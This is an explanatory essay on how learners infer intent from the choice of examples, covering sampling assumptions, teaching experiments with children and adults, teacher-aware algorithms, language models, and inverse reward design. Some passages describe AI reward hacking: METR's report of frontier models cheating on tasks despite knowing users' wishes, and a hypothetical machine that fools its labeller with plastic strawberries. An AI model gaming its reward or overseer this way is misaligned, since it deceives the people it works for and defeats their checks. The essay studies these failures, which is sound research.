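# Whether a learner that infers intent from the choice of examples is easier or harder to align

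## What the choice of examples can tell a learner

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a program that recognises strawberries, an engineer collects pictures, marks the ones that contain strawberries, and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the marks. A *selector* is whoever or whatever chooses, labels or scores the examples a learner trains on. It can be a teacher, an engineer, a paid rater who compares two answers, or another program that checks whether a piece of code runs. The *intended concept* is what the selector wants the learner to learn or pursue, as opposed to what the examples alone determine.

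The choice of examples carries information beyond the examples themselves. When a greengrocer reaches past cherries, tomatoes and apples to hold up three strawberries, an onlooker learns not only that those three items count but also that the greengrocer passed over the others. A learner can use this extra information if it infers why the selector chose some items and not others. Whether such a learner is easier or harder to align is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

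Two training methods come up repeatedly in the dispute. *Finetuning* trains a model on additional data after its initial training, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. *Reinforcement learning* lets the learner act, gives the result a score, called the *reward*, and strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns the reward. It might give a point for reaching the target and deduct a little for each step on the grass. A designer writes a reward function much as a teacher labels pictures, to convey what counts as success, and tends to write it with particular situations in mind.

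### Two views of a learner that models its selector

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take a hopeful view in *Inverse Reward Design*. They argue that a reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations for which the designer wrote it. They assume the designer is fallible but got the behaviour roughly right in the cases she had in mind. A robot that knows this can allow for wishes she never wrote down, or at least detect when her instructions don't cover a situation.

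In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) worries that a machine could learn the wrong concept from its teacher's examples. He imagines a person who teaches a machine about strawberries by pressing a button whenever one appears. A machine that understands that person well enough will find that "whatever gets the button pressed" fits the record better than "strawberry", which doesn't account for the presses the person made by mistake.

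Both views start from a person whose examples leave something unsettled, and both assume a learner that can reason about that person. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a designer who mainly errs by leaving things out, and their robot aims at her true objective from the start. Yudkowsky's labeller gives some wrong answers, and his machine's only objective is the one it infers from the labels.

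### Why examples leave the concept open

Any short list of examples fits many concepts. Austin, Dallas and Houston are all cities in Texas, and they are all cities in the United States. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a puzzle that psychologists call the number game. A program produces whole numbers up to 100 by a hidden rule, and a player has to guess which other numbers it would produce. The numbers 2, 16 and 4 fit the rule "powers of two", but they also fit "even numbers" and "any number at all".

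Adding examples does not help if they are all of one kind. A thousand strawberries fit "red fruit" exactly as well as three do. To distinguish "strawberry" from "red fruit", the learner needs an item that belongs to only one of them, such as a cherry, and the selector will supply a cherry only if she thinks of cherries or happens to come across one. A *blind spot* is a kind of case that the selector did not consider or cannot judge correctly. In a blind spot, the examples give either no guidance or bad guidance.

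The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two failures that can follow. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but applies it wrongly to new data. For example, a system that saw only strawberries in training might learn the goal "red fruit" and bring home cherries. In goal misspecification, the objective that developers set is an imperfect proxy for what they intended. A labeller who accepts plastic strawberries causes this problem no matter how many examples she provides.

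### The sampling assumption

A learner faced with several surviving concepts needs some way to rank them. Bayes' rule gives one. Write *h* for a hypothesis about the concept and *d* for the data, that is, the examples. Then

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The term on the left is the learner's degree of belief in *h* after seeing the examples. On the right, *P(h)* is the prior, the degree of belief before seeing them, and *P(d | h)* is the likelihood, the probability of these examples if *h* were the true concept. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate concepts and makes the probabilities add up to one.

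The likelihood depends on the selector, because a learner can't work out how probable the examples were without some assumption about how they were chosen, called a *sampling assumption*. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) point out that most formal models of learning ignore this and in effect treat the data as a fairly uninformative random draw. They distinguish three assumptions a learner might make.

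Under *weak sampling*, the selector picks objects at random, without regard to the concept, and then labels them. If there are *n* objects in the room, each has probability 1/*n* of being picked. Under *strong sampling*, the selector picks at random from only the objects that fit the concept. If the concept covers |*h*| objects, each has probability 1/|*h*|, so an example is more probable under a small concept than under a large one that also includes it.

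Suppose a table holds 100 objects, including 30 red fruit, 10 of which are strawberries. The selector shows three examples, putting each one back before taking the next, and all three are strawberries. The learner is considering only "strawberry" and "red fruit".

With weak sampling, the probability of drawing those three particular objects is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. It is one in a million if the concept is "strawberry" and one in a million if the concept is "red fruit". Three strawberries in a row would be a surprise, but an equal surprise either way, so the data favour neither concept and the learner's opinion stays where it was. (A cherry with the label "no" would have settled the matter at once. Weak sampling gets much of its information from the negatives.)

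With strong sampling, the probability is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000, if the concept is "strawberry", and 1/30 × 1/30 × 1/30, or one in 27,000, if it is "red fruit". The data now favour "strawberry" by 27 to 1. A learner that began undecided ends up about 96 per cent sure of "strawberry". It would assign about a 4 per cent chance that a cherry counts, while the learner that assumed weak sampling would still assign 50 per cent. With a prior of 9 to 1 in favour of "red fruit", a learner would end up favouring "strawberry" by only 3 to 1.

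Psychologists call this preference for the smaller concept the size principle, and it strengthens quickly as examples accumulate. In the number game, seven of the numbers up to 100 are powers of two and 50 are even, so a single example of 2 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 7 to 1, and the examples 2, 16 and 4 together favour it by about 364 to 1.

A textbook chapter, *Sampling assumptions*, shows that the same examples can support different conclusions depending on who chose them. A teacher takes three blue circles from a pile of shapes and calls each one a "wug". In another version, the teacher picks only the first, a child picks two more blue circles, and the teacher confirms that those are wugs too. The learner sees three blue wugs both times. If the teacher chose them all, the absence of any other colour is a clue that wugs have to be blue, but if the child chose two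 of them without knowing what a wug is, the colour may reflect only the child's taste.

### Choosing in order to teach

Strong sampling still describes a selector who picks at random within the concept, but teachers choose more helpful examples than that. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare two sets of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. A random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either set. Only the second is useful for teaching, because a newcomer who saw the first would probably conclude that "even number" means "the number 2".

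*Pedagogical sampling* is the assumption that the selector picked the examples because they will lead the learner to the right concept. Shafto and colleagues write it as

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The teacher favours examples that would make a learner believe the true concept more strongly, and α controls how much she favours them. At zero, she picks at random among the examples that fit; as α grows, she settles on the most convincing ones. The learner uses the teacher's distribution as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other, and Shafto and colleagues look for a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other.

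The table of fruit shows how much this adds. Suppose that α is 1 and that the teacher expects the learner to assume strong sampling and start out undecided. A teacher with "red fruit" in mind can choose among 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences of three. Of these, 26,000 contain at least one red fruit that is not a strawberry and would leave the learner certain of "red fruit". The other 1,000 contain only strawberries and would leave it giving "red fruit" a probability of 1 in 28. The teacher chooses each sequence in proportion to the probability it would lead the learner to give "red fruit", so it produces any particular all-strawberry sequence with probability 1 in 729,000. A teacher with "strawberry" in mind can choose only among the 1,000 all-strawberry sequences and produces each with probability 1 in 1,000. The three strawberries now favour "strawberry" by 729 to 1, and the ratio rises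 further if teacher and learner continue to anticipate each other.

So the same fruit can give odds of 1, 27 or 729 to 1, depending only on what the learner assumes about the person who chose it. If the greengrocer held up strawberries because they were nearest, the learner's extra confidence is unfounded.

The evidence that real learners reason this way is mixed. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people generalising properties followed the size principle more often when the experiment made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on the number game and a version with cities. The models showed no strong sign of following the size principle when asked directly, but began to show it when the prompt stated the properties of each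 number or city. With those prompts, GPT-4o's answers on the number game were close to people's.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to OpenAI's o1-mini. Of the statistical models they fitted to its answers, the one that ignored the size of the concepts matched them worst, which suggests that size influenced the answers. However, o1-mini seldom generalised from a single example, while people did so readily. All these language models are several generations old. Both experiments also put the examples in a prompt, so they leave open what a model learns from the selection of examples during training, when the examples change the model itself.

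### Believing and pursuing

The discussion so far concerns what a learner believes about its selector. Here, "believes" need only mean that the learner's behaviour fits some assignment of probabilities. What the learner pursues is separate from what it believes. For example, a student who knows exactly which essays an examiner likes can use that knowledge to learn history or to get better marks.

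AI systems show the same gap between knowing what someone wants and doing it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, which tests AI models, reports that leading models cheated on tasks even though they understood what their users wanted. When asked ten times whether one such plan to cheat fitted the user's intention, OpenAI's o3 answered "no" every time.

The gap can also arise without a rival goal, when a model's default reply ignores information the model holds about what the user wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares their own work and wants either recognition or criticism. A simple classifier could predict which one the sender wanted from the internal activity of each of the six open models tested. Yet three of the six respected a wish for recognition only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, and otherwise offered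 feedback nobody had requested. The classifier's success shows only that the information is present inside the model, not that the model believes it in the ordinary sense.

*Tracking the selector* means learning or pursuing whatever the selector accepts instead of the concept she intended. A learner can model her habits exactly without tracking her, as long as it uses that model to work out what she intended. It can also track her without any model of her, if training has reinforced whatever she approved.

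The distinction matters most where the person giving the examples or writing the reward has a blind spot, because a learner that knows about the blind spot can either correct for it or exploit it. The designer in *Inverse Reward Design* never thought about lava when she wrote her robot's reward function. A robot that works this out can treat the missing penalty as an oversight and steer around the lava. Yudkowsky's labeller cannot tell a good plastic strawberry from a real one, so a machine that works this out and is trying to get the button pressed can make plastic strawberries.

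The knowledge alone doesn't make the robot cautious. The robot also has to aim at what the designer wanted and prefer safe routes when it is unsure, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pair their inference with a planner that avoids risk. Asking a question would also correct the designer's blind spot more easily than the labeller's. The designer merely failed to think of lava, so she could give a sound answer if the robot asked about it. But if the machine holds up a plastic strawberry and asks the labeller whether it counts, she will still press the button.

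## People who teach and learn from chosen examples

People often teach by example, and psychologists can control who picks the examples and what the learner is told about them. Human teaching is therefore a good way to test whether learners benefit from asking why they were given these examples and not others. The experiments show that they do, but that asking this also leads them to miss what the teacher left out.

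### How teacher and learner anticipate each other

Shafto and colleagues describe teaching with two equations. The first is the pedagogical sampling rule: the teacher picks examples *d* in proportion to the learner's resulting belief in her concept *h*, raised to the power α. The second is Bayes' rule with that teacher inside it:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

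A learner who assumed random examples would put 1/*n* or 1/|*h*| where this one puts the teacher's probabilities.

Since each equation depends on the other, Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who picks examples at random. They work out what a learner would conclude from those examples, then which examples a teacher would pick for that learner, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing. The result is a *fixed point*, a pair of strategies that another round would not change. There can be more than one, and the starting guess determines which one the process reaches. They set α to 1 throughout. They claim only that people's choices come close to the result, not that people run through these rounds in their heads.

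They illustrate the method with a "line game" played on a strip of three squares. The concept is an unbroken run of one, two or three squares, so there are six possible concepts. The teacher points to two squares and tells the learner whether each is in the run. Suppose she marks square 1 as inside and square 3 as outside. The run could be square 1 alone, or squares 1 and 2. If she had picked the squares at random, the two runs would be equally likely.

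But a teacher who had only square 1 in mind could have marked 1 as inside and 2 as outside, which fits no other run. A teacher who had squares 1 and 2 in mind had no pair of marks that would rule out every other run. The learner therefore favours the two-square run by 5 to 3 after one round of the calculation, and is certain of it at the fixed point, even though the teacher never marked square 2.

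### Why two examples land in opposite corners

The rectangle game extends this to two dimensions. A teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it, and a learner tries to draw the rectangle. To calculate the model's predictions, Shafto and colleagues divided the board into a six-by-six grid and allowed sides of two to five squares, which gives 196 possible rectangles.

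Suppose the teacher may mark two squares inside a three-by-three rectangle that sits one square in from a corner of the board. If she marks the centre square and a neighbour above, below or beside it, 70 or 80 of the 196 rectangles contain both, depending on the neighbour. If she marks two opposite corners, only 25 do, the right one and 24 larger ones. A learner who assumes weak sampling considers all the rectangles that contain both squares equally likely, so he gives the right one a probability of 1 in 25 when she marks the corners and 1 in 70 or 80 when she marks the centre and a neighbour. With α at 1, the teacher is about three times as likely to mark a given pair of opposite corners as the centre and a given neighbour.

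If the learner expects this, the larger rectangles become less likely and the tightest one more likely. For example, one of the 24 larger rectangles is five squares by five. A teacher with that one in mind would be 25 times as likely to mark its corners, which no other rectangle on the grid contains, as to mark two squares well inside it. The learner's shift toward the tightest rectangle makes corners even more convincing in the next round. In the end the learner draws the smallest rectangle around the two points, and the teacher, expecting this, marks opposite corners.

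Teachers tend to place negative examples near the rectangle's edge for a similar reason. A point just outside the rectangle rules out many more alternatives than a point far from it. Shafto and colleagues note that a learner who expected no help would need six particular points to be certain of a rectangle, four just outside it and two inside. With a helpful teacher, two points can support a strong guess.

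### What the students did

Seventy-three students at the University of Louisville played the game. Eighteen of them taught first and then learned, and 26 only learned. The experimenters told both groups that the points they saw as learners came from a teacher who wanted to help. The other 29 had no teacher, so they clicked on two points they chose themselves and found out whether each lay inside the rectangle.

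When teaching, the students chose examples much as the model predicts. After correction for the area of each zone, they placed positive examples in the corners at a rate of .87, compared with .13 elsewhere. Random clicking would have given equal rates. Of the negative examples, .97 fell in the zone nearest the boundary.

As learners, students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with two positive points near the corners and with negative points close to the boundary. Students who had picked their own points did neither. But when one point was positive and the other negative, only students who had taught first placed the positive one in a corner. The others who believed a teacher had chosen the points did the opposite. In a later experiment about which parts of a device switch on which others, students who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, while those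 who had not showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they used, so they don't have to work out a teacher's choices entirely by reasoning.

The rectangle experiment does not isolate the effect of the sampling assumption, because the comparison group chose its own points and so differed from the others in what it saw as well as in what it believed. There was also no teacher. The experimenters generated the points from preset patterns, so learners who believed a teacher had chosen them were mistaken, although they were still trying to find the right rectangle. The results show how people use a belief in a teacher, but they don't measure how much people gain when that belief is true.

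Shafto and colleagues separated the two factors in a second experiment. They gave 28 students at Berkeley 27 "widgets", which were cards with a line on each. Most lines were close to an average length and a few were much shorter or longer. When asked to pick three cards to teach someone what widgets look like, nearly half the students chose one short, one medium and one long. Another 84 people then saw three cards, either chosen by a teacher or drawn at random. Within each group, the experimenters told half the people that a teacher had picked the cards and the other half that the cards had been drawn at random.

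People who were told that a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines as widgets, whether or not this was true. The range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them. The model predicts this too, because three random cards tend to cluster around the average, and a learner who thinks a teacher chose them to mark the extremes will mistake the ends of that cluster for the limits of the concept.

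The effect extends beyond lines and rectangles to language learning. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Hsu and Griffiths in which adults were given a set of examples with one combination missing. Those who took the examples to be a speaker's own utterances judged the missing combination less acceptable than did those who were given the same items in a classification task with feedback. The absence is evidence that the combination is unacceptable because the speaker could have used it and never did.

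### What a teacher leaves out

The same inference can mislead a learner when the teacher leaves out something true. For *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) built a toy out of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. A yellow tube squeaked when pulled out of a purple one, a hidden button lit up a blue tube, a small pad played notes, and mirrors in a pair of black tubes reversed the child's face. Eighty-five preschoolers, mostly four and five years old, played with it in a science museum.

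The experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways. She told 25 children that she would show them how her toy worked, and she made it squeak twice. She did the same for 20 others but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. She pretended to another 20 that she had just found the toy and had made it squeak by accident. The last 20 saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play and work out what the toy did.

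| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable adult's lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| The same lesson, broken off | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.3 |
| An accidental squeak | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | not counted | 1.15 |

Children who had a complete lesson found fewer of the other functions than children who had no lesson. They stopped playing sooner, which explains part of the difference, but they also tried fewer things in the first minute. The most informative comparison is with the children whose lesson was interrupted. They heard the same words and saw the same demonstration of the squeak, and the only difference was that they had a reason to think the adult might have gone on to show them something else.

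A simpler toy shows why this inference is sensible. Suppose the toy squeaks, and a child thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that it also lights up. A teacher makes it squeak and stops. If she had been pressing parts at random, or had to leave in a hurry, the child would have no reason to change that estimate.

A teacher who knows the toy and wants to teach it has a reason to show its light, if it has one, because the squeak alone would leave the child unsure. With α at 1, one round of the teaching equations cuts the child's estimate of the chance of a light from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4. The next two rounds cut it to 1 in 6 and then 1 in 8. At the fixed point, a teacher who knew of a light would always have shown it, so the child is sure there isn't one.

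This calculation assumes that the teacher knows every function of the toy and is free to show them all. If she has never discovered the toy's light, she will give the same lesson a well-informed teacher would give for a toy without one, and the child will conclude just as confidently that there is no light. A learner who made no such assumptions wouldn't know about the light either, but would still give it an even chance and might look for it. The pedagogical learner has less reason to look, because they treat the teacher's omission as evidence that there is no light.

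In the museum, the children's assumption was false for a different reason. The experimenter knew all four of the toy's functions and deliberately showed only one. The children had nothing to gain from pleasing her, so a wish for approval does not explain the result, and a learner that wants the right answer can still copy a teacher's omission.

In the equations, the remedy is to allow for the teacher's ignorance. Suppose the child gives a 1 in 5 chance that the teacher has never found the light, and assumes that she would otherwise show it. If the lesson doesn't include a light, the probability that there is one is then 1 in 6 instead of zero, which might be enough to make pressing a few more parts worthwhile. But the child needs some idea of how ignorant the teacher is. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that even a teacher who knows everything anyone has found can't know what remains to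 be discovered, and they suggest letting children explore before the lesson starts.

Their second experiment shows that whether children make this inference depends on who is being taught. Sixty-four preschoolers either had the lesson themselves, watched the experimenter give it to another child, watched her give it to a parent, or overheard her making the toy squeak for her own amusement. Out of three other functions, children found an average of 0.50 after their own lesson, 0.75 after watching a lesson to another child, 1.31 after watching a lesson to a parent, and 1.00 after overhearing the squeaking.

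Bonawitz and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a teacher picks examples to suit what her pupil already knows, so a bystander can learn from what she leaves out only if the bystander knows roughly the same things as the pupil. Children seem to assume that other children share their knowledge, but not that adults do. They may also have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although they learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases.

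### Algorithms that expect a teacher

A program can make the same assumptions if someone builds them in. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, first looked at how people teach rules that are harder to convey than a rectangle. They gave 39 online workers plain English descriptions of four regular expressions, which are patterns a computer uses to search text: three or more of the letter *a* in a row, exactly five digits, anything that ends in *s*, and anything in square brackets. The workers wrote strings of characters that did or did not fit the patterns, as if they were teaching a friend.

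Their examples were far from random. Many of the negative ones were near misses, which people often made by changing a character or two in a positive example, such as turning 12345 into 1234A for the five-digit rule. In a group of similar examples like these, the positive one usually came first. About 6.6 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Ouyang and Frank then compared two programs on these lessons. One assumed weak sampling. The other calculated how likely a helpful teacher would be to write this set of examples for each candidate rule, assuming the teacher was writing for the first program and preferred short lessons. This is one round of the teaching equations, without iterating to the fixed point. The program that assumed a helpful teacher did at least as well across the settings they tried, and in one case gave the correct rule a probability of 0.8 where the other gave it 0.25. The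 task was easy, since each program had only three rules to choose from. Both programs also tolerated some wrong labels, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that mislabelled examples would especially harm a learner that assumes a helpful teacher.

They also showed the lessons to people, and a few of the wrong guesses resemble what happened with the toy. Some people thought the five-digit rule required digits in increasing order. A teacher might type 12345 simply because it is the obvious choice, but a learner who looks for a purpose in every detail of the example is likely to conclude that the order matters. The error here comes from a habit of the teacher's rather than an omission.

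Both of these programs need a list of candidate rules, and a neural network doesn't have one. It has a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns by nudging them a little after each example to reduce its error. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, adapted the idea to this kind of learning. In each round, a teacher who knows the right parameters looks at a batch of 20 random examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to them. An ordinary learner adjusts to that example alone. The teacher-aware learner makes a second adjustment:

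$$\nu_{t} = \nu_{t-1} - \eta\, g_{\text{chosen}} - 2\beta\eta^{2}\,\bigl(g_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{g}\bigr)$$

Here ν stands for the parameters, *t* counts the rounds, and η is the step size. The gradient *g* is the direction in which the error on an example grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The new term, which contains *ḡ*, compares the gradient of the chosen example with an average over the batch, in which each example is weighted by the learner's estimate of how likely a teacher was to choose it. This moves the parameters towards values that would explain why the teacher preferred this example to the others. β is how deliberate the teacher is in the learner's model, and when it is zero the learner reduces to an ordinary one.

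Yuan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the teacher-aware learner never does worse than the ordinary one. In their tests, it learned much faster to fit lines, classify images and work out the rewards on a small map, even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had rejected. It could also learn from a teacher who always picked the least helpful example, as long as β was set to a negative value to reflect this. So the advantage comes from having the right model of the teacher and doesn't require the teacher to be helpful.

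Yuan and colleagues then put people in the teacher's place. Each participant saw a five-by-five map of good, bad and neutral tiles, and chose the most useful of ten arrows to show the learner which way to move. On all five maps the teacher-aware learner got closer to the true rewards than the ordinary learner did, though not as close as with a machine teacher. When the teacher picked arrows at random, the advantage disappeared, because the teacher-aware learner treated those choices as deliberate. All these teachers could see the whole map, so the tests leave out the case that caused trouble with the toy, in which the teacher has no example of part of the concept to offer because she does not know that part exists.

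### Language models as learners and as teachers

These algorithms assume that a teacher chose their examples because their designers gave them a formula for how a teacher chooses. Designers don't write such a formula into a language model. It learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people explaining things to other people, and may or may not have learned to infer why someone chose an example.

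A test would need the same examples with two different accounts of who chose them, as in the widget experiment. In the number-game studies, Padmanabhan and colleagues told every model that a computer program had produced the numbers, and Bazigaran and Sohn did not vary the chooser either. Both studies can still show whether a model prefers a small concept to a large one that also fits, which is a consequence of strong sampling but might have other causes.

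The models had trouble with that narrower point even though they knew the relevant facts about numbers. GPT-4o could already say almost perfectly which numbers were even, prime or powers of two, yet it improved when the prompt listed these properties. Worked examples of the reasoning had a similar effect. Without such help, Llama 3 8B said yes 85 per cent of the time when asked whether the program would produce some further number, compared with 24 per cent for people.

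Bazigaran and Sohn measured how far answers were from a Bayesian model's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the size principle made the Bayesian model fit o1-mini worse but people slightly better, reducing their distance from 0.36 to 0.33. The number game is therefore weak evidence that people assume strong sampling. The widget experiment is much better evidence that people consider who chose the examples, because changing only the cover story changed their answers.

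In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) studied how models infer a concept from examples. They gave five small models, trained only to predict text, lists of four random members of a familiar concept, such as birds or prime numbers. The models' internal response to a list was close to an average of the four words, adjusted to emphasize features that tend to help in finding what words have in common. The same adjustment worked for all the lists, including lists from concepts not used to fit it.

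A model that works this way doesn't need to calculate how likely each candidate concept was to produce the examples, which is the step where a Bayesian learner uses its assumption about the chooser. The model could still be sensitive to the chooser, since a sentence about a teacher might change how it responds to the words that follow. The lists had no such sentence, so the experiment didn't test this.

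There is better evidence about language models as teachers. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave models a puzzle in which a pupil moves through a network of points and collects rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the path the pupil took and may reveal one connection. A good teacher works out from the path which connections the pupil doesn't know and reveals the one that would help most, while a lazy teacher just points to wherever the rewards are large.

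Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose like the good teacher. People were more divided, with one group reasoning about the pupil and another following the rewards. Harootonian and colleagues also tried asking the models to name three connections the pupil might not know before they taught, which had helped people in an earlier study. The models gave sensible answers, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

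So a language model can often choose information to suit a pupil, which is the teacher's half of the two equations. The learner's half is to assume that someone chose the examples that way and to draw conclusions from what is missing. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It found that models changed their confidence in a translation less after a teacher's deliberate correction than after a glimpse of the teacher's own attempt. But the study tested how far models trust a hint and didn't involve learning a concept from examples.

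These studies therefore don't test whether language models are sensitive, as people are, to how examples are chosen. In a simple test, an experimenter could describe the same three widgets to a model in two prompts, telling it in one that a teacher chose them and in the other that they were picked at random, and check whether the model infers a narrower concept in the first case.

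## A robot that treats its reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted

The preschoolers with the pipe toy inferred from a gap in the lesson that the toy did nothing else. A learner can avoid this mistake if it knows which cases the teacher was thinking about, because it can then treat gaps anywhere else as uninformative. Inverse reward design applies this idea to a robot. An engineer takes the teacher's role and selects a reward function. The function she writes down, called the *proxy reward*, may differ from the true reward she has in mind.

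### From the proxy to the true reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects the ground to be dirt and grass, and would rather the robot kept off the grass. She adjusts the reward function on a training map until the robot takes a sensible route. The map has no lava and her reward function has no penalty for it, so a robot that maximises that function somewhere else may drive straight into lava.

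In inverse reward design, the robot knows what the training map looked like and uses the proxy to infer what Alice wanted. For each reward function she might have in mind, it estimates how likely she would have been to choose this proxy. It assumes that the better a proxy makes the robot behave on the training map, judged by her true reward, the more likely she is to choose it.

To put this in symbols, describe a path ξ by a list of counts φ(ξ): steps taken, squares of grass crossed, squares of lava crossed and so on. A reward function is a list of weights *w*, one for each count. The reward for a path is *w*·φ(ξ), which means each count times its weight, added up. The model of the designer is then

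$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*}\cdot\tilde\phi\bigr), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\bigr]$$

Here *w̃* is the proxy weights, *w\** is the true weights and *M̃* is the training environment. The distribution π is Alice's prediction of the paths a robot would take there if it followed the proxy, and φ̃ is the average of the counts over those paths. So *w\**·φ̃ is how well she can expect the robot to do on the training map by her own standards. β measures her skill as a designer and works like the teacher's α. The higher it is, the more reliably she picks a good proxy.

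Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true reward:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\bigr)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\bigl(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi'\bigr)\,d\tilde w'$$

*P(w)* is the prior. *Z̃(w)* sums the same exponential over every proxy *w̃′* that Alice could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the average counts that proxy would have produced. Dividing by *Z̃(w)* turns a score into a probability. It also keeps the robot from reading too much into a high score, because if any proxy would have scored well under *w*, this proxy's high score is no evidence for *w*.

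*Z̃(w)* is also the hard part to compute, because the robot would have to plan a route for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from watching someone act. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do on the training map, then treats that behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot assumes she is a better designer.

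Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's inference to the way people interpret language. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Models of it start with a literal listener, add a speaker who chooses words for that listener, and then add a second listener who reasons about the speaker. Alice is like the speaker, since she writes her reward function for a robot that will follow it literally. The robot that reasons about Alice is like the second listener. The reasoning stops there, after one round, instead of repeating until it reaches a fixed point.

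The comparison doesn't hold for lava. A listener can learn from the missing "all" because the word would have changed what the sentence conveyed. But a penalty for lava would have changed nothing Alice could see on her training map, so the robot can't learn anything from its absence.

### The lava example in numbers

Suppose the true weight on each square of lava is −10, 0 or +10, and the robot considers these equally likely before it sees the proxy. The proxy's weight on lava is 0 because Alice never changed that setting. On the training map, the robot crosses no lava whatever it does, so the term *w*·φ̃ is the same for all three candidates. *Z̃(w)* is also the same for all three, because no other proxy could have led the robot over lava either, so the robot still considers them equally likely after seeing the proxy.

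The robot is now on a new map, where reaching the gold earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1. It can take a straight route of five steps that crosses one square of lava, or a detour of seven steps that crosses none.

| True weight on lava | Reward for the straight route | Reward for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 13 |
| 0 | 15 | 13 |
| +10 | 25 | 13 |
| Average of the three | 15 | 13 |
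| Worst of the three | 5 | 13 |

A robot that plans for the average reward crosses the lava. Planning for the average reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, and here the average weight on lava is 0, the same as in the proxy. So although the robot has inferred that the lava might be terrible, it behaves exactly as if it had not. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava, and would take up to nine extra steps to avoid it.

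Alice's proxy and the training map together give the robot reason to be confident about dirt and grass but not about lava, so worst-case planning makes it careful about lava in particular. Worst-case planning wouldn't help a robot that took the proxy literally, because that robot would consider only a weight of 0 for lava. It also wouldn't help a robot that ignored the proxy, which would have as much reason to fear dirt as lava.

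The robot would reach a different conclusion if Alice's training map did include lava, with the same two routes, and she could choose between one proxy that sends the robot across and one that sends it round. With β at 1, she would choose the crossing only about 1 time in 3,000 if the true weight on lava were −10, 88 per cent of the time if it were 0, and almost always if it were +10. After seeing her choose the crossing, the robot would lower the probability that lava is harmful from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 5,600. In practice the robot plans for the worst among a sample of reward functions drawn from its beliefs. A sample of a few hundred would probably contain none in which lava is harmful, so the robot would cross.

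Worst-case planning has its own problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in an appendix. Only differences between rewards matter, but the worst case also depends on where zero is set. Suppose an engineer records "lava squares minus one" instead of "lava squares". The straight route now scores 15 whatever the weight on lava, while the detour scores 23, 13 or 3. For each weight, the difference between the two routes is the same as before, so what Alice wants hasn't changed. But the detour's worst case is now 3, which is lower than the straight route's 15, so the cautious robot crosses the lava.

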